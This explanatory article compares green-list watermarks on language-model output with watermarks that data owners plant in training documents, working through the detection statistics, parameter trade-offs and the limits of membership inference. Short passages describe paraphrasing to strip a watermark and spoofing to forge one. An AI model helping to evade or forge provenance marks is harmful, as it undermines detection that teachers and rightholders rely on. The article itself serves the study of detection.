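# Green-list watermarks on language model outputs compared with watermarks in training data

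## What question does each kind of watermark answer?

A text watermark is a pattern that readers do not notice but that someone with the right secret can test for. In work on language models, the term covers two things. An output watermark is a statistical signal that a provider, the party that runs a model, adds while the model generates text, so that someone can recognise the text later. A training-data watermark is a signal that a data owner adds to documents before releasing them, so that the owner can later recognise a model trained on them. The green-list watermark can be used for both. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed it for model output in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, and other researchers have since adapted it to mark datasets.

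Suppose a teacher suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay, and a newspaper suspects that a company trained a chatbot on years of its online articles. The teacher wants to know where a text came from, so the teacher's test takes a text as input. The newspaper wants to know whether its articles are part of the chatbot's training history, which it can't see. Its test therefore takes a model as input, and whoever runs the test needs some way to query that model.

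*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) cites the New York Times's December 2023 suit against Microsoft, in which a key piece of evidence is that ChatGPT can reproduce long passages of the newspaper's articles. Few other rightholders can hope for such evidence. A large news organisation may have its articles copied all over the internet, but a model that passes once over its training data will not memorise word for word a document that appears there only a couple of times. Owners who mark their documents in advance can look for a subtler sign than verbatim copying.

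### How a model picks a word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 or more. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one. For a token $k$ with logit $l_k$:

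$$p_k = \frac{\exp(l_k)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i)}$$

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) offers a handy example, a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely next words, and "sugary" is not. Suppose these were the only candidates, with logits of 2, 1 and −4. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.02, and the probabilities come to 73.0%, 26.8% and 0.2%. The software then draws one token at random with those odds, adds it to the text and starts again for the next position. (It can also simply take the likeliest token every time.)

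An output watermark acts at the moment of this choice, so it needs more than one plausible next token. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens, and is usually calculated in bits as $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. The weather example has an entropy of about 0.86 bits; a perfectly even spread over 50,000 tokens would have 15.6. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", nearly all the probability is on "Mathematica", so the entropy is close to zero. Computer code often has low entropy too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues explain that low entropy causes two problems. A person and a machine will write much the same thing, which makes their text hard to tell apart, and pushing the model towards a different token makes the text worse.

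The provider has to steer the model's choice of tokens in a way that it can reconstruct afterwards and that outsiders cannot guess. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. A keyed hash also takes in a secret number, the secret key, so that only someone who has the key can feasibly compute the result. In the green-list scheme, the provider hashes the key together with the last few tokens, and the result determines which part of the vocabulary the model will favour at the next position. Anthropic compares its own watermark, which uses a different method, to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look random, but an observer who knows pi and has a record of the game can work out afterwards that the players probably used it.

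Data owners also use secret randomness. In the simplest method Wei and colleagues tried, the owner uses a secret random seed to generate a string of random characters, then appends that string to every document in the collection.

### What a positive test means

Both tests start from a null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that the tester hopes to rule out. For the essay, the null hypothesis is that the text was produced without knowledge of the green lists. For the chatbot, it is that the model was not trained on the marked collection.

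The tester computes a score and then a p-value, which is the probability of a score at least that extreme if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose the key places half of the vocabulary on the green list at every position. A student who doesn't know the key will choose a green token about half the time, so the probability that ten tokens in a row are all green is 1 in 1,024, a p-value of about 0.001. The newspaper can get a p-value by comparing how well the suspect model predicts the inserted string with how well it predicts many random strings that the newspaper could have inserted instead. A model that wasn't trained on the inserted string should predict it no better than the others, except by chance. If the model predicts only one in a thousand of the random strings as well as the inserted one, the p-value is again about 0.001.

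To get a yes-or-no answer, a tester picks a threshold in advance and declares a detection when the p-value falls below it. A false positive is a detection when the null hypothesis is true, and a false negative, or miss, is a failure to detect when it is false. If the p-values are valid, the false positive rate is no higher than the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the detector will flag at most about one unmarked text in a hundred.

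A p-value is the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high as the text being tested, not the chance that the accused is innocent. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own results for its new text watermark: at a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology. If 10 of 1,000 such student answers came straight from ChatGPT, the detector would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 10 of the 990 honest answers, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent. If 200 of the answers came from ChatGPT, it would flag about 160 of them and about 8 honest ones. The threshold is the same in both cases, but the share of flagged students who are innocent depends on how common cheating is, which the test doesn't measure. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly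 used a stricter threshold, with about 3 false positives in 100,000, which would probably clear all 990 honest students but would also miss more of the short marked texts.

The result also falls short of what the teacher wants to know. Anthropic says explicitly that a detected mark shows only that its model Claude was probably involved at some point, and that it cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. A student who writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it will hand in a marked text, because Claude chose every word of the English. A student who asks Claude to fix only the grammar will probably hand in an essay with too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes the reverse of the translation case, in which a student has Claude write the whole essay, swaps in some synonyms and avoids detection.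 Similarly, proof that a company trained on the newspaper's articles is important evidence in a copyright case, but, as Wei and colleagues note, such training does not immediately amount to infringement.

### Who marks, who tests and who would like the test to fail

The provider of a language model adds the watermark to its output, and the large providers now do this. Google has marked text from its Gemini consumer products since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), and Anthropic began with the Claude models it released from August 2026. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes OpenAI's method, textGrain, as a cross between the green-list watermark and a scheme that leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average.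 The pressure to mark text comes from the EU AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable in a machine-readable way, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

Detection needs only the text and the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed their detector to work without loading or querying the language model, so it is fast and takes little compute. They also allowed for publishing the detection algorithm, but a published rule would show a cheat which words to avoid. Their alternative is to keep the key secret and put the detector behind a controlled interface. Providers now roughly follow this second approach, so teachers depend on them for access. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that detection is in private preview for eligible organisations, including educational ones. OpenAI is admitting approved researchers and expert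 organisations case by case. The law firm PLMJ reads the EU's code of practice as also restricting watermark detection in free-form text to specialists. An individual teacher will therefore probably have to go through an institution and ask each provider separately, since Anthropic's key can detect only Anthropic's mark.

A student who passed off a chatbot's essay as their own wants this test to fail because it can get them punished. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that if platforms used watermarks only to estimate how much of their content is synthetic, no individual would have a reason to evade them. The provider has mixed motives for watermarking. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) points out that users can move to a competitor that does not watermark, and that the party paying for the watermark may not be the one that benefits from checking it.

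*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) describes training-data watermarks using a data owner, Alice, and a model owner, Bob. Alice marks her documents before Bob can collect them, keeps the key, and later tests Bob's model. Bob controls access to the model, and if he used her documents without permission, he wants the test to fail. Alice therefore has to get her evidence from Bob's system, unlike a teacher with a suspicious essay, who already has the text to test.

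The methods differ in how much access the data owner needs to the model. Wei and colleagues assume access to the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, which commercial interfaces do not always reveal. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2025) also requires these probabilities, and compares them with those from a separate scoring model. Alice's test in the 2026 paper feeds marked text to Bob's model and examines its prediction for each next token, which is costly if every token requires another paid query. Two other methods need only the text that the model writes. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) plants unusual pairings of words and looks for them in the model's output. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) collects a model's answers to prompts and scores the tokens where several options were plausible. All of these methods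 require the owner to mark the data before releasing it, so they cannot help with an archive that a company scraped before it was marked.

| | Output watermark | Training-data watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester examines | A text | A suspect model |
| Who places the mark | The provider, during generation | The data owner, before release |
| Who holds the key | The provider | The data owner |
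| Who runs the test | The provider, or an organisation with access to its detector | The data owner |
| Access needed | The text, plus the key or the provider's detector | The key or seed, plus the model's token predictions or, for some methods, only its generated text |
| Who wants it to fail | A user hiding the model's part in the text | A developer hiding the use of the documents |

The two main attacks on these tests are paraphrasing and spoofing. Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. A student might paraphrase the chatbot's essay, by hand or with another model, to weaken the provider's pattern, and a developer might paraphrase the newspaper's articles before training so that the model never sees the marked wording. Spoofing is meant to cause a false accusation. A forger can spoof an output watermark by producing a text that carries a provider's mark although the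 provider's model did not write it, or spoof a training-data watermark by causing a model to test positive although its developer did not train on the owner's documents.

### One word, and sometimes one method, for both

Researchers do not always specify which kind of watermark they mean. Wei and colleagues call theirs "data watermarks" and distinguish them in a footnote from marks that identify machine-written text. The method does not always identify the kind of watermark either. A string of random characters at the foot of an article would be useless for marking a chatbot's essay, since the student would just delete it, but the green-list method can serve either purpose. In the 2026 paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, Alice runs her documents through a paraphrasing model with a green-list watermark switched on and publishes the result. Any model that trains on enough of this text picks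 up a faint, detectable trace of her key, an effect that researchers call radioactivity. *Leave No TRACE* uses a similar method, in which the owner releases only the watermarked rewrite.

While the paraphraser is running, Alice, like the provider, has a model, a key and a green list at each step. If she later runs the detector on her own published article, the result will be positive, but this shows only that she marked the article herself. To learn anything about Bob, she has to run the detector on his model's predictions.

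## How does a green-list watermark mark text, and how is it found?

Text with a green-list watermark contains more words from the green lists than chance would produce, and anyone who can reconstruct the lists can find the watermark by counting those words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) describe a hard version, which forbids all other words, and a soft version, which only makes them less likely.

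### From a hash to a word

The model first computes its logits as usual. Before drawing the next token, the software takes four more steps:

1. It hashes the secret key together with the last $h$ tokens of the text. The number $h$ is the window width.
2. It feeds the hash to a random number generator, which puts a share γ of the vocabulary (the green fraction) on the green list and the rest on the red list.
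3. It adds a constant δ, the logit bias, to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax to the altered logits and draws a token with the resulting odds.

The window then moves forward one token, and the software builds a new list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a green fraction of one quarter, 12,500 tokens are green at each position. A word that is green after "the" may be red after "a". Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a one-token window in their main experiments.

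The hard rule uses no bias and never draws a red token. This makes detection very easy. With half the vocabulary on the green list, 16 tokens with no red ones are enough to clear the paper's usual threshold. However, the rule can block words that the text more or less requires. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", but the random split will put "Obama" on the red list about half the time, and the model then has to write something else.

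The soft rule mostly avoids this. Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight by $e^{\delta}$, and softmax then scales everything so that the probabilities again add up to one. If $p_k$ is a token's original probability and $P_G$ is the total probability of all green tokens, the new probability is

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{\delta}\,p_k}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)P_G}\ \text{ for a green token,}\qquad \hat p_k = \frac{p_k}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)P_G}\ \text{ for a red one.}$$

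A common choice is δ = 2, which multiplies green weights by about 7.39. In the weather example, "overcast" had a probability of 73% and "grey" 27%. If "grey" is green and the other words are red, its logit rises from 1 to 3, which raises its probability to 73% and lowers that of "overcast" to 27%.

Suppose one green token has a probability of 30% and every other candidate is red. The bias multiplies the green token's weight by 7.39, from 0.30 to 2.22, while the red tokens' combined weight stays at 0.70. The green token's probability therefore rises to 2.22 / 2.92, or about 76%. If a red token is nearly certain and the green tokens together have a probability of only 0.1%, the same factor raises their weight to 0.0074 against 0.999, and their probability to about 0.7%. The model will therefore still write "Obama" after "Barack" whichever list "Obama" is on, and that position will carry hardly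 any evidence of the watermark.

### Counting the green tokens

To test a text, the detector splits it into tokens, rebuilds the green list at each position from the key and the few tokens just before it, and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the prompt or the whole text, so a passage copied from a longer answer can still test positive.

If the null hypothesis is true, each token has a probability γ of being green. In a text of $T$ scored tokens, the expected number of green ones is $\gamma T$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}$. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the actual count $G$ lies above the expected one:

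$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Kirchenbauer and colleagues open their paper with a 36-token sample from OPT-6.7B, an open model released by Meta, marked with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. Nine tokens should be green by chance, but 28 are. The z-score is (28 − 9) / √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 7.3. (The paper prints 7.4, with a p-value of about 6 in 100 trillion.) An unmarked 56-token answer to the same prompt has a z-score of 0.31.

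Converting a z-score to a p-value relies on the normal curve, which fits poorly at the extremes when a text is short. The exact probability of 28 or more green tokens out of 36 is about 5 in 100 billion, several hundred times larger than the printed figure, but the difference would not change anyone's decision. The error matters more for a text of only six tokens, all green, again with γ = 0.25. Its z-score is 4.2, above a threshold that only 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed. In fact, one in 4,096 unmarked six-token texts would exceed it, roughly eight times the expected rate. For very short texts, a tester should calculate the probability directly from the binomial distribution.

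### How much uncertainty the mark needs

To predict how many green tokens a text will contain, Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed a measure of entropy that falls when one or a few tokens hold most of the probability. They call theirs spike entropy. For a list of probabilities $p$ and a constant $m$, it is

$$S(p,m)=\sum_k \frac{p_k}{1+m\,p_k}.$$

Each token contributes its probability divided by a factor that grows with that probability, so a very unlikely token contributes nearly all of its probability and a dominant token contributes a much smaller fraction. The sum is lowest, at $1/(1+m)$, when one token has all the probability, and comes close to 1 when the probability is spread evenly over a large vocabulary.

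Their theorem gives a minimum for the expected number of green tokens. If the average spike entropy over a text of $T$ tokens is at least $S^{\star}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G]\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma e^{\delta}}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma}\;T\,S^{\star},\qquad\text{with } m=\frac{(1-\gamma)(e^{\delta}-1)}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma}.$$

The formula puts the green share of real text between two extremes. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the fraction in front is 0.88 and $m$ is 0.76. If the model always puts all the probability on one token, spike entropy is at its minimum of 0.57, and the green share is 0.88 × 0.57 = 0.50, the same as in unmarked text. If the probability is always spread evenly across tokens, spike entropy is close to 1 and the green share is about 88%.

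In the main test, OPT-1.3B continued news articles from a large collection of web text, generating about 200 tokens each time with the same γ and δ. A text counted as detected if its z-score was above 4, which requires just over 128 green tokens and has a nominal false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. The average spike entropy was 0.807, so by the theorem a typical text should contain at least 142 green tokens. The texts contained 159.5 on average, and the detector identified 98.4% of about 500 texts.

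The theorem predicts a detection rate of at least 98.6% for a text of average entropy, which is very close to the observed rate, but partly by luck. With the actual average of 159.5 green tokens, the detector should miss a typical text only about 5 times in 10 million, so nearly all of the misses must come from texts with unusually low entropy. Kirchenbauer and colleagues confirmed this. When they excluded the quarter of the texts with the lowest spike entropy, the detector caught all 375 that remained.

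The paper includes two of the misses. In one, the model was continuing a local sports report and reproduced a player's quotation almost word for word from the original article. The spike entropy was 0.58, barely above the minimum, and the z-score was −1.13, so this marked text had slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance. The other was a list of ice hockey results, where rigid date and time formats left the model few choices, and the z-score reached only 2.4. A model that has memorised a passage puts nearly all its probability on the next word of that passage, and δ is too small to change that. A chatbot that recited a newspaper article would therefore barely mark it, though a person originally wrote those words.

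These experiments give weaker support for the false-positive rate. No setting produced more than one false positive in about 500 human-written texts. This is reassuring, but 500 texts are far too few to check a rate of 3 in 100,000. That rate comes from the theory and holds only if the tokens behave like independent coin tosses.

### Why repeated phrases count once

Repetition breaks that assumption. With a window of one token, the green list after "Barack" is always the same, so if "Obama" is green there once, it is green there every time. For example, a person might write a 1,000-token page of photo captions in which "Barack Obama" appears 50 times. With γ = 0.25, about 250 tokens should be green. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", the detector counts that one coincidence 50 times. The expected count rises to about 288, which gives a z-score of 2.7 and a p-value of about 0.003.

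The detector should therefore score each combination of window and next token only the first time it appears, and leave repeats out of both $T$ and the green count. The captions then give a z-score close to zero. A wider window also helps, because longer sequences recur less often. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that skipping repeats can also make real watermarks easier to find, since a repeated phrase is usually predictable and so carries little signal.

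Repetition is common even with wider windows. In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used a three-token window to examine long reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. In traces of up to 2,048 tokens, 16% of positions repeated an earlier window when the model answered everyday questions, and 34% did when it solved programming problems. A detector that counted all these repeats could be badly miscalibrated. They also set each detector's threshold from its scores on 10,000 unmarked answers tested with ten different keys, rather than relying on theory alone for the false-positive rate.

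### Choosing γ, δ and h

A provider has to fix the three settings before generating any text. The bias has the most obvious effect. These are the detection rates that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured on texts of about 200 tokens:

| Logit bias δ | Green fraction γ | Detected at z > 4 | Detected at z > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
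| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 99.8% |

Raising δ from 1 to 2 makes a large difference, and raising it from 2 to 5 adds little on texts of this length. A larger bias also makes the text worse. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, and each is green half the time. With δ = 2, the likelier word's probability is 99% when only it is green, 55% when only the other is green, and 90% when both are on the same list. The average is 83%, so the watermark makes the model pick the less likely word about 17% of the time instead of 10%.

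This loss does not occur when one of the two words is certain, or when they are equally likely, since the list then favours each equally often. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore expect this loss at choices of moderate entropy. They measured quality by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less probable according to a language model, and used a larger model than the one that wrote the text. They also found that beam search, in which the software keeps several continuations and chooses the best overall, gives a strong mark with little increase in perplexity. With eight continuations, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the average z-score passed 5 after 35 tokens.

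The choice of green fraction is less straightforward. A short green list makes each green token better evidence, because an ordinary writer would hit it less often. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that γ = 0.1 gave the best trade-off between average z-score and perplexity. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, recommend considerably longer lists. They measure quality by KL divergence, which is zero when the marked probabilities equal the original ones and grows as they move apart. If green tokens hold about a share γ of the probability before the bias, their share afterwards, γ′, and the divergence per token are approximately

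$$\gamma'=\frac{e^{\delta}\gamma}{1+\gamma(e^{\delta}-1)},\qquad D=\delta\gamma'-\ln\!\left(1+\gamma(e^{\delta}-1)\right).$$

For a fixed δ, the divergence is small for very short and very long green lists and largest in between. With δ = 2, it peaks at a green fraction γ of about 0.21. Two different list lengths can therefore produce the same distortion, and Wang and colleagues show that the longer list detects more marked texts whenever the provider wants to detect at least 80% of them. Their procedure is to set a limit on distortion, calculate the δ that reaches this limit for each γ, and choose the pair with the highest predicted detection rate. The provider does this once, before generation.

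The two recommendations probably differ in part because a higher average z-score does not always mean a higher detection rate. For a budget of 0.1, a text of 50 tokens and a false-positive rate of 5%, the formulas of Wang and colleagues give an average z-score of 3.7 for γ = 0.1 and 3.1 for γ = 0.5, ignoring any dependence between tokens. The detection rates are 92% and 95%. Scores vary much more from text to text with the shorter green list (γ = 0.1), so more of them fall below the threshold even though their average is higher. A provider that cares about missed texts should choose γ by the detection rate.

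The formulas are approximate, however, because they assume that green tokens hold about the same share of probability at every position, which isn't true of real text. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, they predict 88% green tokens, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues observed 80%. Wang and colleagues report a very close fit between predicted and measured green shares, but they let the fitted line have any slope, so the fit supports the ranking of settings more than the exact percentages. They also ran most of their tests on small, older models such as GPT-2.

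A single value of δ also has uneven effects from one position to the next. Deng, Seif and Xie (2026), in *Watermarkability*, calculate the smallest bias that will bring the green tokens' total probability up to a target τ. If that total was $M$ before the bias, the answer is

$$\delta=\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}-\ln\frac{M}{1-M},$$

or zero if $M$ is already high enough. For a target of 90%, a position where the green tokens start with half the probability needs a bias of 2.2. One where they start with 0.1% needs 9.1. Deng and colleagues then trained a small add-on that shifts the model's own predictions towards whichever tokens the watermark requests, and applied only the bias that was still necessary. Compared with a fixed bias of 20, which is almost a hard rule, this lowered perplexity by 46% on the very small OPT-125M but by only 5% on the larger Qwen3-8B.

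Their target was 99%, which suits watermarks that encode a message, where nearly every token must comply. For detecting a chatbot's essay, that target would lose the main advantage of the soft rule. The calculated bias is largest where the model is most certain of a red word, so the model would again have trouble writing "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" were red.

A wider window makes repeats rarer and the lists harder for an outsider to work out, but changing one word changes the lists at more of the positions after it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a window of two or three tokens for the basic method.

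### Sampling-based watermarks, and what providers use

Other schemes leave the model's probabilities unchanged and replace the random numbers that the software uses to draw from them. Scott Aaronson proposed the best-known of these, Gumbel-max, in 2022, and OpenAI had built it internally by early 2024, according to *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024). The key and the window give every token $k$ a number $R_k$ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest $R_k^{1/p_k}$. Suppose that "overcast" gets 0.5, "grey" gets 0.8 and "sugary" gets 0.99. Their scores are about 0.39, 0.44 and less than 0.01, so the software picks "grey". "Sugary" scores lowest despite its high number because the model gives it a very low probability. Averaged over all possible keys, the software picks each token exactly as often as the model's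 probabilities require. The detector recalculates the numbers and checks whether the text's tokens have unusually high ones.

Researchers call such schemes distortion-free, but plain Gumbel-max has the drawback of always producing the same answer for the same prompt and key. Its successors restore some variety. Google's SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens at random and picks one through a knockout tournament decided by keyed numbers. Meta's TextSeal switches randomly between two keys. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare 6,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers in five languages. The raters had no majority preference in 79% of cases, and in the rest they chose the marked answer 50.9% of the time. The paper also cites a large 2025 comparison, by several of the same researchers, in which Gumbel-max gave a far better balance of detection and quality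 than the green list.

Detection rates also depend on how a provider runs its model. In speculative decoding, a common way to save time, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. When Sander and colleagues tested speculative decoding for TextSeal2, the share of 200-token answers in which they could detect SynthID-Text fell from 89% to 50%, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Detection of their own new method fell by only two percentage points, but the comparison deserves some caution because they were testing a competing method.

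As of late 2026, none of the three large providers that mark text uses the plain green-list method. Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini and has released the code (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic uses a version of the same scheme for Claude, and applies it worldwide because the company has no lasting way to limit it by region. Providers had until 2 December to make older models comply with the EU rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic now lists several older Claude models as marked on a help page, but warns that some may not carry the watermark reliably if a user changes the settings for how randomly the model picks words.

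OpenAI also lets business customers worldwide turn on textGrain for text they generate through its API (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Of the three providers' watermarks, textGrain is the closest to a green list. At every step, the software uses the key to sort the vocabulary into blocks and favours some blocks over others, but it balances these preferences so that each word keeps its original probability on average. It also limits how much the key can reduce the model's randomness, so the same question can still get different answers.

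## How can a mark inserted in documents show that a model was trained on them?

A green-list detector compares the share of green tokens in a text with the share expected by chance. A newspaper that suspects a company of training a chatbot on its articles has no such baseline. It can measure how well the chatbot predicts the articles, but good predictions may mean only that the articles are easy to predict.

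The usual measure is the model's loss. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is

$$L(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A model's loss on a text is zero if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. Training lowers the loss on the training texts. Membership inference is an attempt to infer from a low loss, or a similar sign, that a text was in the training data. Dataset inference does the same for a whole collection of texts.

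### The missing comparison group

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that these methods cannot give a court reliable evidence about a large commercial model. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Evidence is convincing only if the test has a low false-positive rate, so that it would rarely accuse a developer who had left the data out.
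2. To measure that rate, one has to know how the model would have behaved if the developer had left the data out and changed nothing else.
3. Nobody outside the company can find this out. Outsiders don't know what else was in the training data or exactly how the company trained the model, and repeating the training would cost far too much anyway.
4. Any comparison that outsiders can make instead measures something different, so the false-positive rate remains unknown.

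Most of the paper examines the comparisons that researchers have tried. A common one compares a newspaper's older articles with articles published after the company finished collecting its data. The chatbot can't have trained on the newer articles, but they also mention people and events that are missing from its training data, so it would probably predict the older articles better even if the company had used neither group. Other researchers compare articles from just before and just after the cutoff date. These are more alike, but the company may have copied the newspaper's site a year before the cutoff. Neither group would then be in the training data, and the test would miss the earlier articles that were. Cutoff dates are also unreliable. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that some of its training data may be newer than the official date.

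An author might instead compare a published book with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but none of the novels would still predict a page about Harry Potter better than the same page about Leo Osborne, because publication led other people to write about Harry Potter online.

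Even when the comparison texts are well matched, they can give the wrong false positive rate. Suppose a model trained without a certain article has a 50% chance of predicting it very well by accident, and always predicts other articles badly. A newspaper that tried its test on the other articles would see no false positives, although the true rate for the first article is 50%.

Membership inference can also do little better than guessing. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested two leading methods on CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 3 trillion tokens of training data. They compared books known to be in that data with a random selection of similar books that were not. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method rates a text from the training data as more likely to have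 been trained on than a text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The two methods scored 0.51 and 0.52, compared with 0.86 and 0.88 in their original evaluations on other models. Meeus and colleagues attribute the drop to CroissantLLM memorising less because it is small and its training set is large. Part of the drop may also come from the fairer comparison, since Zhang and colleagues list both original evaluations among those with doubtful comparison groups.

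### Drawing the mark at random

The newspaper can create a proper comparison group if it acts before publication. Suppose it makes a list of 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, and hides it in the code of its web pages, where crawlers will copy it but readers won't see it. It later measures the chatbot's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the company didn't train on the articles, the model doesn't depend on which string the newspaper picked, so that string is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If it ranks first, the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If it ranks thirtieth, the p-value is 0.03.

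In general, whatever the model, at most $k$ of $N$ candidates can take the first $k$ places. If the model does not depend on the draw, then

$$\Pr(\text{rank}\le k)\le\frac{k}{N}.$$

The newspaper doesn't need to know the company's data or training methods. The model may happen to predict some strings much better than others, but this could mislead the newspaper only if it had drawn one of the better-predicted strings, and the formula already includes that risk. The probability now comes from a draw the newspaper controls instead of from the company's training run, which it can't repeat.

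Zhang and colleagues set two conditions. The owner must draw the mark at random, independently of the model, so a phrase an editor picked for sounding distinctive doesn't qualify. The mark must also have no influence on what other people write. A meaningless string in a page's code will probably meet this condition, but a catchy name like Harry Potter's would not.

They accept proof without a random draw in one case, when the model reproduces a long passage from a short prompt. An accidental match is extremely unlikely because so many other continuations would be plausible, although nobody can count them exactly. The New York Times uses this kind of evidence.

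### Random strings in practice

Wei and colleagues use this ranking for their random-string mark. There are too many possible strings to test, so the researchers compare the inserted string with a large random sample of the others. In their experiments the inserted string often had a lower loss than every string in the sample. The rank then shows only that the p-value is very small, so they also report a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the inserted string's loss and the average for unused strings. The z-scores are negative because memorisation lowers the loss. The losses on unused strings roughly follow a normal curve, so a z-score of −4 corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in 100,000. The ranking is valid even if the losses don't follow a normal curve.

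To see what makes a string detectable, the researchers trained small models, mostly with 70 million parameters, on 100 million tokens. Adding the string to more documents made it easier to detect, but with little further gain beyond 200 documents. With 100 possible characters, a model that has no information about the string can't average a loss below ln 100, or about 4.6, while a model that has memorised it completely has a loss of zero, the minimum. Once the loss is close to zero, more copies can't lower it much further.

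A longer string still helps at that point, because the loss is an average over the string's characters, and this average varies less between unused strings when the strings are longer. If the characters' losses vary independently, making the string four times as long doubles the z-score.

The share of marked text in the training data matters too. Wei and colleagues put an 80-character string in 256 documents and enlarged the rest of the data, up to 12 billion tokens. As the data grew, a 70-million-parameter model's loss on the string rose, so the mark became harder to detect. A 410-million-parameter model's loss barely changed. When they enlarged the model and the data together, up to sixfold, the mark stayed strong.

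These models are tiny by commercial standards, so Wei and colleagues also looked for random strings that were already in a large model's training data. Users of the question-and-answer network StackExchange sometimes post hashes, the random-looking outputs of functions such as MD5 and SHA-512. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was trained on these posts. Most of its training data is public, so they could count how often each hash occurred and compare BLOOM's loss on it with its loss on random strings of the same length.

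They estimate that detection becomes reliable at about 90 occurrences, using a z-score of −2 as the threshold (a false-positive rate below 5%). Length again made a large difference. One 128-character hash had a z-score of about −10 after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only after more than 100. Two long hashes occurred many times but had weak scores, and most of their copies were in a single document. A newspaper would therefore do better to spread its string over many articles than to repeat it in one. BLOOM's 7-billion-parameter version memorised only the most frequent hashes.

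### Lookalike characters

Anyone who reads a page's code can easily spot a string at the foot of every article. Wei and colleagues therefore tried a second mark, which replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". They used 28 replacements that appear identical in two common fonts. These replacements change the tokens the model receives. For example, the word "dream" is normally one token but becomes four with a lookalike "a".

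In the simpler version, the owner decides at random whether to make each of the 28 replacements and applies the same decisions everywhere, which allows 2²⁸, or about 268 million, patterns. The stronger version makes separate decisions for each distinct word. A set of 256 documents had about 118,000 distinct words with an average of 2.5 replaceable letters each, which makes roughly 295,000 yes-or-no decisions. The owner then measures the model's loss on up to 512 tokens of the marked text and compares it with the loss on the same text under unused patterns. Even with this many random decisions, the mark was only about as strong as a 20-character string.

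Lookalike marks also interfere with each other. Many words have only a few possible lookalike spellings, so if several owners use the method, most of these spellings will end up in the training data. The model then also gets better at predicting the patterns an owner didn't use, which shrinks the gap that the test relies on. Random strings don't have this problem because there are so many of them. The interference makes the test miss more cases, but it shouldn't raise the false-positive rate, since each owner's pattern is still chosen at random.

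### Marks that read like ordinary text

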